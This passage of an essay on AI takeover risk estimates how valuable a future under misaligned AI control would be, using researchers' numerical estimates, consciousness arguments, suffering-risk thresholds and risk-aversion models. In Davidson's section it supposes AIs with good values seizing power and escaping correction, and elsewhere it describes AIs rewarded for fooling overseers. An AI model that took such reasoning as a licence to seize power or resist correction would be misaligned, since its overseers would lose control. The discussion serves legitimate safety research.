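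Unlike the Soviet rule that McMahan considered, this loss might also be permanent. Parents would then know that their children and grandchildren could not reverse it.

For these reasons, Greenblatt thinks most people, given their values, should act much the same whether a takeover would kill 25% of people in expectation or 90%. Either way, humans would lose power and the long-term future would probably be much worse. Similarly, Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

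The death toll makes little difference to the acceptable risk, even in Bostrom's simplest model, which counts only people now alive. If a failed AI launch killed half of humanity instead of everyone, and the survivors lived another 40 years on average, the highest acceptable risk of failure would rise only from 97.1% to 98.6%. The change is small because those 40 years are little compared with the gain the model assumes from a successful launch.

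But one commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. For them, whether AI is worth its dangers could depend on how many people a takeover would kill. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI would lower the chance of a war that kills half of humanity by two percentage points and raise the chance of a takeover by 1.5 points. The lower risk of war would save 1% of humanity in expectation. The added risk of takeover would kill 0.75% in expectation if a takeover kills half of all people, and 1.35% if it kills 90%. Someone who counts only deaths should therefore accept AI in the first case and reject it in the second.

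## How much value an AI-controlled future would hold

On the long-term value scale, the number of people an AI kills while taking power matters much less than what it does with the future. The *takeover value* measures how good that future would be, where 1 is as good as the future expected without a catastrophe and 0 is an empty future.

Published guesses range from almost 0 to about 1, so the choice of guess can decide many net-risk calculations. In the invented example near the beginning, AI lowered the expected loss from war and extinction by 1.6 percentage points but brought a 5% chance of takeover. AI was clearly not worth the danger if the takeover value was 0, but would have been at any value above 0.68.

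### The baseline

The loss from an AI takeover depends on how good a future humans would actually have created, not on the best future they could have created. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a common view that outcomes are all or nothing and depend only on whether developers align AI. On that view, the distinction would hardly matter. It matters a great deal if humans would fall far short of the best future, as MacAskill expects.

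In the table, the best feasible future has a value of 1 and a human future has an assumed value of 0.10, so the takeover value is the value of the AI's future divided by 0.10.

| Value of the AI's future | Takeover value | Effect of a takeover on expected value | Shortfall from the best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | Loses 80% | 98% |
| 0.08 | 0.8 | Loses 20% | 92% |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | Gains 20% | 88% |

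The last column hardly changes, although the first takeover is a disaster and the third is an improvement.

The baseline is an average, so it can be very different from the most likely human future. Suppose an AI's future would certainly be worth 0.02, while a human future has a 90% chance of being worth 0.01 and a 10% chance of being worth 0.91. The AI's future would be twice as good as the human one nine times out of ten, but the human average is 0.1, so a takeover would still destroy 80% of expected value. *p utopia is more important than p doom* makes the related claim that a future run on normal human values adds hardly anything to expected value compared with a utopia. Someone who pictures only a typical human future may therefore underestimate how much value a takeover would destroy.

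Human control can also mean control by one person. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson compares an AI that seizes the world with a person who uses AI to seize it, and leans towards thinking the person would be worse. A net-risk calculation can include such a person's rule as a separate catastrophe or as one of the human futures in the baseline, but should not count it twice.

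His original notes, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, drew comments about which human futures belong in the comparison. One reader wanted to compare the average world where humans control AI to the average world where AI is in control, and was not confident that control by the US government, for example, would go well. Another answered that safety work mostly affects close cases, turning worlds that would narrowly fail to align AI into worlds that narrowly succeed. An AI that humans had almost aligned is more likely to keep some human values, so the takeovers that safety work can prevent may be less bad than average.

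### The case for almost nothing

Nate Soares expects misaligned AI to turn the reachable universe into a wasteland. In 2022, he and his colleague Rob Bensinger sorted possible futures into seven grades. The table gives his forecasts for humans who somehow never build superintelligence, first assuming nobody else interferes and then assuming they may meet aliens.

| Grade | Meaning | Humans left alone | Humans who may meet aliens |
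|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling space with glorious human civilisations | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling space with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 3% | 21% |
| Conscious meh | Worse than that, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% | 15% |
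| Unconscious meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Soares stresses that these numbers are off the cuff. The last column combines a 50% chance that aliens overpower humanity, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that humans keep control. He expects misaligned AI to fall almost entirely under "unconscious meh". If we assume it falls there entirely, his other figures imply that a random alien species has about a 40% chance of producing a pretty good future, a 50% chance of one of the two "meh" grades, and a 5% chance of a weak dystopia.

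Soares ranks humans with an aligned superintelligence highest, almost by definition, since he assumes that they have solved every problem in aiming it at what they would ideally want. He suspects that value drops greatly at each step from there to humans without superintelligence, then to aliens, then to misaligned AI.

The grades rank futures but don't show how much value each one holds. Soares gives unaided humans an 82% chance of some kind of utopia, yet thinks giving up superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse than using it well. Both can be true because a weak utopia might hold 90% of the potential value or a tiny fraction of it. Calculating a takeover value from the table therefore requires further assumptions, except where one of the futures is worth nothing. For example, if the AI's future is worth nothing, the takeover value is 0 whatever humans would have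 achieved.

Soares ranks misaligned AI below aliens because aliens also evolved. Natural selection favours creatures that survive and reproduce, often in groups, and some of the drives it produces in aliens may resemble ours. AI developers instead select for whatever makes a system capable. Soares thinks the resulting goals would overlap much less with human ones and might be best satisfied by an endlessly repeated molecular pattern.

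*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* disputes the last step. An AI can value many features of the world, and may value each one less the more it has of it. Such an AI would make a richly detailed universe instead of covering it with one thing. This is a good reply to the picture of endless paperclips but a weaker one to Soares's low estimate, because a richly detailed universe can still contain nothing that matters to anyone except the AI.

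### Which AIs would be good successors

In 2018, Paul Christiano called an AI a *good successor* if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must produce a future worth more than 0.9. Most misaligned AIs would presumably fall short of that. He guessed that, on average, the value of AIs flourishing on their own terms would make up for 25% of what humanity lost by failing to align them, but he thought further reflection could move the figure to 0 or above 90%.

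Christiano thinks people who are relaxed about AI successors are comparing them to children. He finds it just as accurate to compare them to corporations, such as an automated PepsiCo that might spread through the galaxies and maximise its equivalent of profit. Sympathy for an AI is also a poor guide, because companies will be able to design AI that evokes it. And an AI that deserves kind treatment may still have goals that would waste the universe.

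To show that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, Christiano describes a strange way to make one. People simulate the Earth and rerun evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then tell its members about the real world and hand over control to them. If every civilisation did this, each would in effect give up its own planet and receive another. He thinks this would be much better for everyone than each accepting a 10% chance of extinction.

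Selfish civilisations could undermine the shuffle of planets by accepting another planet without giving up their own. But the people running a simulation can test the civilisation inside it, and hand over control only if it would make the same offer to others. If one civilisation in ten passes, they need about ten attempts to find one. They also have a selfish reason to be generous, since they can't rule out that they are being tested in a simulation themselves.

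Christiano calls the scheme implausible and "completely insane" as a practical plan, and one critic objected that predicting an alien society's behaviour might be about as hard as aligning AI. Still, if a civilisation developed from the same range of possibilities as ours, it is hard to say why its future should be worth much less, even though nobody aligned it with us. Small differences, such as planets 10% smaller than real ones, surely wouldn't matter. But companies make AI systems in a completely different way, so the argument shows that a takeover value near 1 is possible without making it likely. Christiano would still much prefer aligned AI, because humans could then keep thinking before making an irreversible choice.

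### Similar numbers with different meanings

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, thinks people who worry about AI takeover often put too much weight on the human species. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimate of deaths in a takeover appeared earlier, disagreed with him in an online exchange. Greenblatt expects that a random alien civilisation would achieve 50 to 90% of the value that humans would, but that an AI that had taken over would achieve only 10 to 30%.

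Greenblatt estimates that, if AI takes over, the future would be 10 to 30% as valuable as one under human control, a loss of 70 to 90%. If aliens would otherwise settle 64% of the space humanity left behind, as in Finnveden's simulation, a takeover by an AI that kept them out would be worse than extinction on any combination of Greenblatt's figures.

When Greenblatt asked for numbers, Barnett said that misaligned AI built immediately would achieve 15% of the value of aligned AI built immediately. That is within Greenblatt's range, but Barnett was measuring something different, because he places much of the value on people alive now and their communities and relationships. He argues elsewhere that if only total wellbeing counts, aligning AI with human preferences is plausibly about neutral, which would put the value of an AI takeover near 100% of the value of aligned AI.

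| Estimate | Value of the AI's future | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | Almost 0 | Humans with aligned superintelligence |
| Greenblatt | 10–30% | Human control |
| Christiano | About 25%, but possibly 0 or over 90% | Aligned AI |
| Barnett, by his own values | 15% | Aligned AI built at the same time |
| Barnett, counting only total wellbeing | Plausibly about 100% | Aligned AI |

These are all personal judgements. Greenblatt said he had spent about a day on the question, and guessed that everyone whose view he might defer to had spent less than three years on it in total.

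Barnett's last estimate also depends on rejecting any special concern for humanity. He regards wanting to preserve the human species for its own sake as a prejudice in favour of one's own kind. Someone who values humanity for its own sake will put a lower value on AI takeover, even if they agree with him about everything the AI would do. Soares takes a position in between. He would welcome strange minds having fun in ways he can't understand, but points out that the wish to include other kinds of minds is itself a human value, which an AI or an alien may not share.

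### Whether the AI would be conscious

If only conscious beings can have good lives, a future controlled by an unconscious AI that created no conscious beings would have no value. Soares thinks this is the likely result. To show that something can act intelligently without experiencing anything, he imagines a machine that acts at random and resets time whenever the universe does not end up full of paperclips. The machine would seem to plan brilliantly and to defend itself against anyone who interfered, even though it did no thinking.

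Nobody can build such a machine, so the example proves only that, in principle, something can steer powerfully towards a goal without being conscious. Soares also believes that human consciousness is a fairly accidental product of our evolution. He gives a 90% chance that if people built hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1% would be conscious.

If misaligned AIs were usually conscious in the other 10% of cases, and produced futures worth 0.3 on average, those cases alone would give takeover a value of 0.03. This is low, but Soares's own uncertainty is enough to keep the figure from being zero.

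Barnett thinks consciousness is probably common among sophisticated minds. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, although the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If they are right, consciousness may have evolved at least twice. Leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information rather than by anything special to living tissue. In *global workspace theory*, for example, a mental state is conscious, roughly, when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. An AI could be built with a similar structure, and training it to act in complicated environments might make it more likely to develop one.

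Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that an animal has to learn with the same brain it uses to act, a constraint that applied to evolution but doesn't apply to AI developers. Pain and pleasure may be how the brain does both at once. In ordinary AI training, a separate procedure adjusts the system after it acts, and the system never receives the reward as an input. Shah gave about a 20% chance that something like this explains why animals have feelings and AIs might not.

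The octopus is fairly good evidence that consciousness doesn't need a humanlike brain. It is weaker evidence about AI, since octopuses, like humans, have bodies to protect and must learn as they go. Even so, people know so little about consciousness that a confident denial that AIs would be conscious seems hard to justify. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AIs would be conscious would halve the value they would otherwise assign to a future under AI control, assuming that unconscious AIs would create nothing of value. If what matters is whether beings get what they want, such a future may have value even without consciousness.

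### Whether anyone has to aim at value

A conscious AI could still use most of the universe for things that contain no experience. Barnett replies that humans might do the same. Few people are utilitarians or want to create as many happy beings as possible. Birth rates are falling, and people who breed conscious animals in huge numbers mostly do it for food. Many would rather leave a wild habitat untouched than replace it with computers full of happy minds.

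He therefore expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. The number of conscious AIs would depend mainly on whether conscious workers were cheaper than unconscious ones, and that would probably be the same whether humans or AIs were in charge.

Greenblatt thinks this overlooks where most of the value would come from. A computer designed to run the best possible experiences could produce far more wellbeing than one running digital workers who happen to have feelings. A small share of the future's resources could therefore produce most of its value, if someone used that share to run such experiences.

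How much this matters depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose humans would devote 1% of their resources to creating wellbeing and a misaligned AI would devote 0.1%. Each remaining unit of resources produces one unit of wellbeing as a by-product.

| Wellbeing from each unit of resources used on purpose | Total under humans | Total under AI | Takeover value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
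| 1,000 | 10.99 | 2.00 | 0.18 |

With a tenfold advantage, most of the value comes from by-products, so a takeover changes little. With a thousandfold advantage, humanity's larger share of altruists accounts for nearly all the difference. But if the AI devoted 2% of its resources to wellbeing instead, the same thousandfold advantage would make its future almost twice as good as ours. Greenblatt's point therefore implies that more value depends on who controls the future, but not whether humans or the AI would do better.

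Barnett also questions the line between deliberately creating wellbeing and ordinary consumption, because an AI that selfishly gives itself an extremely happy life adds as much wellbeing as one that gives the same life to somebody else. Greenblatt answers that selfish beings have little reason to create more of themselves, and that ten billion people, however rich, would turn galaxies into wellbeing very inefficiently. Barnett thinks this may count against humans, since a small, rich human population might produce less wellbeing than a vast population of AIs who each consumed less.

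Humans who kept control could also change their minds and create an AI civilisation if it turned out to be better than ours, so the expected value of a human-controlled future already includes some of the value of good AI successors. Barnett objects that this helps only if humans would make the right choice, and he doubts that their values are especially likely to lead them to it. Greenblatt expects human values to change far more over the next ten million years than over the last 2,000, and expects thoughtful people to converge to a large extent on views like his own. Neither expectation has much evidence behind it, but the case for preferring human control to AI control relies heavily on the expected convergence.

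### What a seizure of power suggests about an AI's values

The takeover value covers only AIs that take over, which may be worse than AIs in general. Davidson thinks current models are kinder and more honest than most people, largely because companies reward them for it. But he explains why AIs that seize power could still be worse than people who do. Suppose we score values so that people average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. AIs average 1, but we know so little about them that their standard deviation is 3. If everyone who scores below −1 seizes power, the people who do so average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8. The AIs that take over are worse, despite the higher average for AIs overall, because AIs' possible values cover a wider range.

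Davidson then qualifies this reasoning by arguing that an AI with excellent values might seize power because it was confident that it could do more good than humans. Respect for the law and *corrigibility*, a willingness to let people correct it, would normally stop it. A takeover shows that developers failed to make the AI corrigible, but it is only moderate evidence that they also failed to give it good values.

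To quantify the strength of that evidence, suppose that developers give 70% of AIs good values. Suppose also that a takeover by one of these AIs would produce a future worth 0.8, and that a takeover by any other AI would produce one worth 0.05.

| How much more likely AIs with bad values are to seize power | Chance that an AI that seizes power has good values | Takeover value |
|---|---|---|
| No more likely | 70% | 0.58 |
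| Three times | 44% | 0.38 |
| Ten times | 19% | 0.19 |

Greenblatt thinks a takeover would be strong evidence that humans had failed to make the AI they wanted, which fits the lower rows of the table. Barnett disagrees, and objects that "takeover" is vague and might also describe European imperialism or the power of politicians. Greenblatt uses the word to mean a coup or revolution by AIs that bypasses the normal ways of transferring power. A takeover in that sense would nearly always mean that the AI's makers had lost control against their wishes.

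In the comments on Davidson's notes, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic suggested that the two failures might occur together, because if aligning AI is hard, developers are more likely to end up with an AI that seizes power, and its values are also likely to be worse. This seems right, since companies use much the same training methods to make an AI obedient and to make it good. This link favours the second or third row over the first. An exception would be an AI whose makers had taught it to care deeply about human welfare but not to accept correction.

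People who seize power are also unlikely to be typical. Davidson expects them to be self-obsessed and lacking in empathy, and some may be cruel or want revenge, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. But a ruler with complete security and enormous wealth has fewer reasons to harm anyone. One commenter who used to work at the Center on Long-Term Risk recalled that researchers there often discussed the question, and that several people concluded human takeover would probably be better than AI takeover in expectation.

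### Whether training on human text passes on human values

Companies train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, and Barnett thinks this will give even misaligned AIs values fairly close to ours. He finds it bizarre to expect an AI trained on human text to be more alien than actual aliens. Davidson also expects AIs to pursue goals that humans would recognise, because humans and AIs seem to divide the world into many of the same concepts.

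Understanding a value is different from holding it, as Barnett acknowledges. Shah illustrated the difference with a simple model in which people could express a million value systems in ordinary moral concepts, but humanity holds only a thousand of them, with equal weight on each. A misaligned AI learns the same concepts but picks its values from the million at random. If your own values are among humanity's thousand, they get a thousandth of the weight under human control and, on average, a millionth under the AI. The takeover value by your standards is then 0.001.

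Barnett replied that the same reasoning should make people worry about their grandchildren. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago, and future generations may abandon utilitarianism. Shah would be worried if his descendants thought the only glory was in war, but he expects to have much more in common with them than with a misaligned AI. Barnett also doubts that all value systems are equally likely. Creating lots of good experiences is a simple aim, and many kinds of conscious mind might arrive at it. Shah thinks people arrive at it partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which an AI might lack.

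Giving some weight to both views produces a much higher takeover value than Shah's model alone. If there is a 10% chance that AIs would arrive at your values as often as humans do, and Shah's model is correct otherwise, the takeover value is about 0.1. So to justify a very low value, you would have to be very confident that good values are hard to arrive at independently.

Experiments with older models suggest that human text does not determine how an AI behaves. In one study, GPT-3.5 cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for human players. In another, several generations of AI agents played a game about giving to others. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, while groups of GPT-4o agents stopped giving altogether. Both models had learned from human writing, so the difference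 probably came from how their makers trained them. The models had nothing to lose in these games, so their generosity is hard to interpret.

Later training may matter even more as AI systems do more work on their own. Davidson expects companies to train them heavily on tasks that can be set and marked automatically, such as programming. This could reward a strong drive to finish tasks on time, use resources efficiently and avoid anything unnecessary. These habits are useful in an employee, but an AI that cared about little else might fill the future with efficient projects that have no value to anyone. Davidson still expects such AIs to keep some of the kindness that companies also train into them, and to create a lot of value while wasting large parts of the future.

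Greenblatt is more worried about what an AI would learn from its rewards. He imagines one that spends the equivalent of 100 million years predicting low-quality web text, and is then rewarded only for results, even those it gets by fooling its overseers. Another critic pointed out that neural networks often learn goals their trainers never intended. One network that was supposed to recognise tumours learned to recognise rulers instead. That mistake was easy to describe once researchers found it, but the critic expected more complex systems to have stranger goals and make mistakes that are harder to describe.

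If Davidson is right about later training, developers can raise the takeover value as well as lower the chance of a takeover. He suggests training a programming AI in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes checking whether it treats them honestly and kindly. Such an AI would probably be less likely to seize power, and if it did, the future under its control would probably be better.

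## When suffering risks reverse the ranking

A future under AI control can be worse than no future at all, and even a small chance of that can make extinction the better outcome. Such a future could involve suffering on an unprecedented scale, the risk of which is called an s-risk. This can happen even if most people are happy. If 99% of an enormous population thrived and 1% lived in agony, the people in agony could outnumber everyone who has ever lived.

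### The threshold

Suppose that an AI takeover normally leads to a mild future worth v, but has a probability q of leading to vast suffering worth −s. An empty future is worth 0, so the takeover is worse than extinction without a successor when

(1 − q) × v − q × s < 0, which means q > v/(v + s)

With v at 0.1 and s at 10, the threshold is 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. An s of 10 is extreme. If the expected human future has a tenth of the value of the best feasible one, as MacAskill supposes, it means a future as bad as the best feasible future is good. The table gives the threshold for other values.

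| Value of a mild takeover (v) | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5% | 0.5% |

When s is much larger than v, the threshold is roughly v/s. If a misaligned AI would create almost nothing of value, as Soares believes, then even a tiny chance of vast suffering is enough to make extinction preferable.

A takeover that crosses the threshold can still be only slightly worse than extinction. With v at 0.1 and s at 10, a 2% chance of vast suffering gives the takeover an expected value of about −0.1, so the loss is about 1.1, compared with 1 for extinction. At a chance of about 10%, the takeover would be nearly twice as bad as extinction.

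If aliens or another species would replace humanity and give extinction a value of e, the threshold falls to (v − e)/(v + s).

The same reasoning applies to human control. A human future worth 1 when it goes well is worse than extinction if it has more than a 9% chance of ending in suffering with an s of 10. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher than that can't use the long-term value scale, because it divides every loss by the loss from extinction, and all the signs flip if extinction would be a gain. They would have to compare catastrophes by the amount of suffering each one leads to instead.

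### How vast suffering could come about

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides s-risks into three kinds: side effects of pursuing other goals, deliberate harm, and suffering that happens without anyone's involvement, like most wild animal suffering. Research on s-risks is recent, and the claims below rest on arguments about motives and technology, with little direct evidence.

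A civilisation spread over many stars might run huge numbers of digital minds as workers, or simulate evolution in detail, including every creature. If these minds could feel pain, and pain was an efficient way to control them, their owners could cause enormous suffering without wanting to. Factory farming is the usual precedent, because people kill the animals for food and not out of cruelty. The meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and about 70 billion in 2020.

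Suffering of this kind seems more likely under AI control. An AI that didn't care about suffering would have no reason to look for painless designs, whereas at least some humans would object to painful ones. But most people tolerate factory farming, so the difference may be small. Philosophers also disagree about whether digital minds could suffer, and if Shah is right about how AI systems learn, useful machines may not need to feel anything. A collapse would remove the danger until industry returned. After that, the danger would depend on how much people in the rebuilt society cared about nonhuman minds.

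Conflict could also lead to suffering on a vast scale, because an agent that wants concessions can threaten to create whatever its opponent hates most. Many people hate suffering, so a threat to torture billions of digital minds might work on them, and the agent might carry it out to make its next threat more credible. An AI that wanted only paperclips would ignore such a threat. The danger is therefore greatest when several parties share power and at least one of them cares about suffering. That is more likely under human control, or in a standoff between humans and AI, than under a single AI with no rivals. The danger would probably also be greater if survivors of a collapse rebuilt a more distrustful world.

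A cruel ruler could also cause vast suffering on purpose. Past dictators could torment people only for as long as the victims lived, but advanced technology might remove that limit. Such cruelty is more likely under human control, especially if one person holds all the power, because most misaligned AIs would have no interest in it. DiGiovanni notes that an AI might still become vengeful if its training favoured revenge, as human evolution did. A collapse would give warlords more opportunities, but their successors would need centuries to regain the technology for cruelty on a cosmic scale.

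The remaining route is a near miss, in which an AI's goals almost match human values. An AI with completely alien goals has little reason to create anything that resembles a person, but one with nearly human goals might fill space with conscious beings, as many people would like, and be wrong about what makes their lives good. For instance, it might value their survival but ignore whether they want to go on living. This can happen only if an AI has control, whether by seizing it or because people handed it over. After a collapse, it could happen only once society had rebuilt and developed AI.

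Near misses, in which safety research only partly succeeds, could make an AI takeover worse than extinction in expectation, even if they improve the typical outcome. Suppose that partial progress raised the value of a mild takeover from 0.1 to 0.3, but also raised the chance of vast suffering from 0.5% to 3%. With s at 10, the expected value of a takeover would fall from about 0.05 to slightly below 0, the value of extinction. DiGiovanni concludes that aligning AI with human intentions is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent s-risks, since people could also use an obedient AI to cause them.

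### Why a war with survivors could be worse than extinction

Brian Tomasik, who has written extensively on reducing suffering, argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on catastrophes and compromise that people who care mainly about suffering should worry about nuclear war. He thinks most catastrophes would leave survivors, and that their main long-term effect would be to make people less cooperative.

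He argues that pandemics, financial collapses and nuclear attacks make further wars more likely, and that war speeds up weapons research, makes governments accept greater risks and makes enemies harder to bargain with. The history of nuclear weapons fits this pattern. The United States built the first bombs during the Second World War, India's programme grew out of its conflict with China, and Pakistan's followed its defeat by India in 1971. If countries raced to build advanced AI in the same way, the winner would, in his view, have little time or reason to respect other people's values, including the wish to avoid creating minds that suffer.

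A more cooperative world could compromise, for example by letting people who want to settle space do so in return for a ban on painful digital labour. Tomasik guesses that a race could make the future 10% to 1,000% worse than a cautious approach would. He also thinks there is well over a one in three chance that people's choices now could affect whether compromise prevents such a race.

If he is right, a person who counts only suffering could rank Parfit's three outcomes differently, with extinction best, peace second and a war that kills 99% of people worst. The war would cause terrible suffering at the time, make later suffering more likely, and leave survivors whose descendants might spread suffering to other stars.

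Whether such a person should want to prevent a given catastrophe depends on how often it would kill everyone. Let e now be the chance that it does, and let g be the proportional increase in expected future suffering if it doesn't. If extinction would end all future suffering, the catastrophe increases expected suffering when

(1 − e) × (1 + g) > 1, which means g > e/(1 − e)

Tomasik cites the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Survey, in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill over a billion people and a 2% chance that one would kill everybody. This implies that about one in five such pandemics would cause extinction, so g would have to exceed 25%. The figures for nuclear war were 10% and 1%, so g would have to exceed about 11%. If only one nuclear war in 2,800 would cause extinction, as the superforecasters' estimate implied, g would only have to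 exceed about 0.04%.

This may help explain why Tomasik partly changed his mind. In a note added in 2015, he wrote that he no longer supported work to reduce extinction risks other than AI, mainly because engineered diseases seemed too likely to kill everyone compared with their chance of only causing chaos. His original argument still looks reasonable for nuclear war. He made an exception for AI because he expected most AIs that wiped out humanity to settle space and spread suffering there themselves.

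Tomasik also lists ways a catastrophe could help. A shared danger can unite enemies. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, two hostile groups of campers cooperated once they faced problems neither could solve alone, and governments founded the United Nations after a world war. People who have suffered may also care more about the suffering of others, and slower technological progress could give them more time to think. He finds these points weaker than the argument about conflict, since wars more often lead to further wars, but nobody has measured either effect.

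The argument matters even to someone who values happiness and suffering equally. In the earlier example, a collapse destroyed about 15% of long-term value. If the collapse also raised the chance of a future with an s of 10 by one percentage point, the loss would rise to about 26%.

### Whether suffering counts for more than happiness

So far, s has given suffering the same weight as happiness, but many people think suffering should count for more. MacAskill estimates in a footnote to *Better Futures* that, after allowing for uncertainty between moral views, bad things such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness. An s of 10 would then become 40 to 100. If a mild takeover contained no suffering and was worth 0.1, the threshold would fall from about 1% to between 0.1% and 0.25%.

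The weight given to suffering also changes which societies are worth having. Suppose a share f of a population suffers as intensely as everyone else is happy. If suffering counts w times as much as happiness, total wellbeing is negative when f is greater than 1/(1 + w). This threshold is half the population if w is 1, a fifth if w is 4, and an eleventh if w is 10.

Some views go further and hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. The best known is negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering. On these views the threshold is zero, because any chance of extreme suffering makes a takeover worse than an empty future. But every realistic human future also carries some chance of extreme suffering, so these views imply that extinction is better than survival under anyone's control. They imply that human control is better than AI control only if it would lead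 to less suffering.

The usual objection is that such a view would prefer an empty universe to one in which trillions of people flourished and one person was tortured. Defenders of the view answer that the trillions who never existed would miss nothing, while the tortured person would suffer a great deal. That seems to me a fair point about whom to help first, but not a convincing reason to think the trillions of flourishing lives count for nothing against one.

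A more modest reason to give suffering extra weight is that the worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers an evolutionary explanation. A predator can end an animal's chances of reproducing within minutes, but nothing can improve those chances by as much in so short a time. Evolution therefore gave animals a capacity for terrible pain without an equal capacity for joy. Designers of digital minds would not face the same constraint, so future pleasures might be as intense as future pains. This is a reply to people who give suffering extra weight because of its present intensity, but not to those who would do so even if pains and pleasures were equally intense.

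### A ceiling on value without a floor

Another argument for reversing the ranking is that value may not grow in proportion to size. Many people feel that the common-sense utopia described earlier is already close to a ceiling on value, and that making it ten times larger would not make it nearly ten times better.

They don't usually feel the same about suffering. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case where the future will be the hell described near the beginning, which fills the solar system, unless someone uses a new technology. The technology would either end civilisation painlessly before the hell began or make the hell ten times larger. It seems plausible that they should use it only if the chance of the larger hell is below one in ten, which implies that a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad. Since we can always imagine a larger hell, there seems to be no limit to how bad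 the future could be.

If value has a ceiling but no floor, even a tiny chance of the worst future can make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If a utopia in one of them would almost reach the ceiling, filling the rest would add next to nothing. But a future that used every system to create as much suffering as possible would be over 10²² times as bad as the utopia would be good. With a v of 1 and an s of 10²², the threshold formula gives a probability of about 1 in 10²², so survival is bad in expectation if the worst future is any more likely than that.

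Nobody can be confident that the chance is so small. It would take only one ruler or AI system with control of all the reachable stars and a wish to make things as bad as possible. The paper expects far fewer future agents to try to maximise the bad than to maximise the good, but "far fewer" is not one in 10²². So the reply has to be about values, and there are two main options:

- Value may have no ceiling. A galaxy full of flourishing people would then be far better than one flourishing planet, even if this is hard to feel, and it could balance the risk of a very large hell.
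- Badness may have a floor. This avoids the conclusion, but it implies that once the world is bad enough, adding another trillion tortured beings makes it hardly any worse, which few people can accept.

The paper's argument is meant as an objection to ceilings, and it is a good one. A ceiling is appealing partly because it stops a tiny chance of an enormous benefit from dominating every decision, but without a floor as well, a tiny chance of an enormous harm dominates instead.

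### Aversion to risk

Even people who weigh happiness and suffering equally, with no limit on either, might prefer extinction if they dislike risk. Richard Pettigrew's *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022) begins with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who can visit a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Every new species gives her the same pleasure. The risky reserve has the higher expected value, at 50 species, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the safe one.

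To allow for this, Pettigrew uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility*. It starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds a weighted gain for each step up to a better one. Ordinary expected value multiplies each gain by the probability p of doing at least that well, while Buchak's theory multiplies it by a function of p, such as pⁿ. If n is 1, the two methods agree. If n is 1.5, an even chance of 100 species is worth 0.5^1.5 × 100, or about 35 species for certain.

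Pettigrew applies the theory to a choice between two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to prevent extinction and improve the future, and the Quiet End Foundation works for a painless end to humanity. A donation to either changes the probabilities of four futures by the tiny amounts shown in the table, in units of one in ten billion.

| Future | Value | Chance without a donation | Change from Happy Future Fund | Change from Quiet End Foundation |
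|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | Almost certain | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in a thousand | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

The crucial assumption is that efforts to secure a long happy future also make a long miserable one slightly more likely, because they may make the future long without making it happy. On ordinary expected value, the Happy Future Fund is still the best choice, since it adds three times as much probability to the best future as to the worst. But Pettigrew finds that the order reverses if n is greater than 1.5, with the Quiet End Foundation best, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund worst.

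On his figures, the reversal begins when n is only about 1.1. A person that averse to risk would still need 47 species for certain to give up the even chance of 100. Such mild caution has a large effect because the long happy future starts with a probability of one in a million, and the theory sharply reduces the weight of very unlikely good outcomes. When n is 1.5, the extra chance of happiness gets about one three-hundredth of the weight of the extra chance of misery, despite being three times as large.

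In a revised version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), Pettigrew makes the long happy future 100 times as likely as the long miserable one and assumes that preventing extinction raises both probabilities in proportion. The reversal then requires an n of about 1.4. But he still gives the happy future only one chance in 100,000. If the happy future had a 50% chance and the miserable one 0.5%, preventing extinction would be better for any n up to about 7. Buchak thinks that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, which corresponds to an n of about 2.6, is close to the limit of reasonable caution. Pettigrew's conclusion therefore depends at least as much on the low probability he gives the happy future as on aversion to risk.

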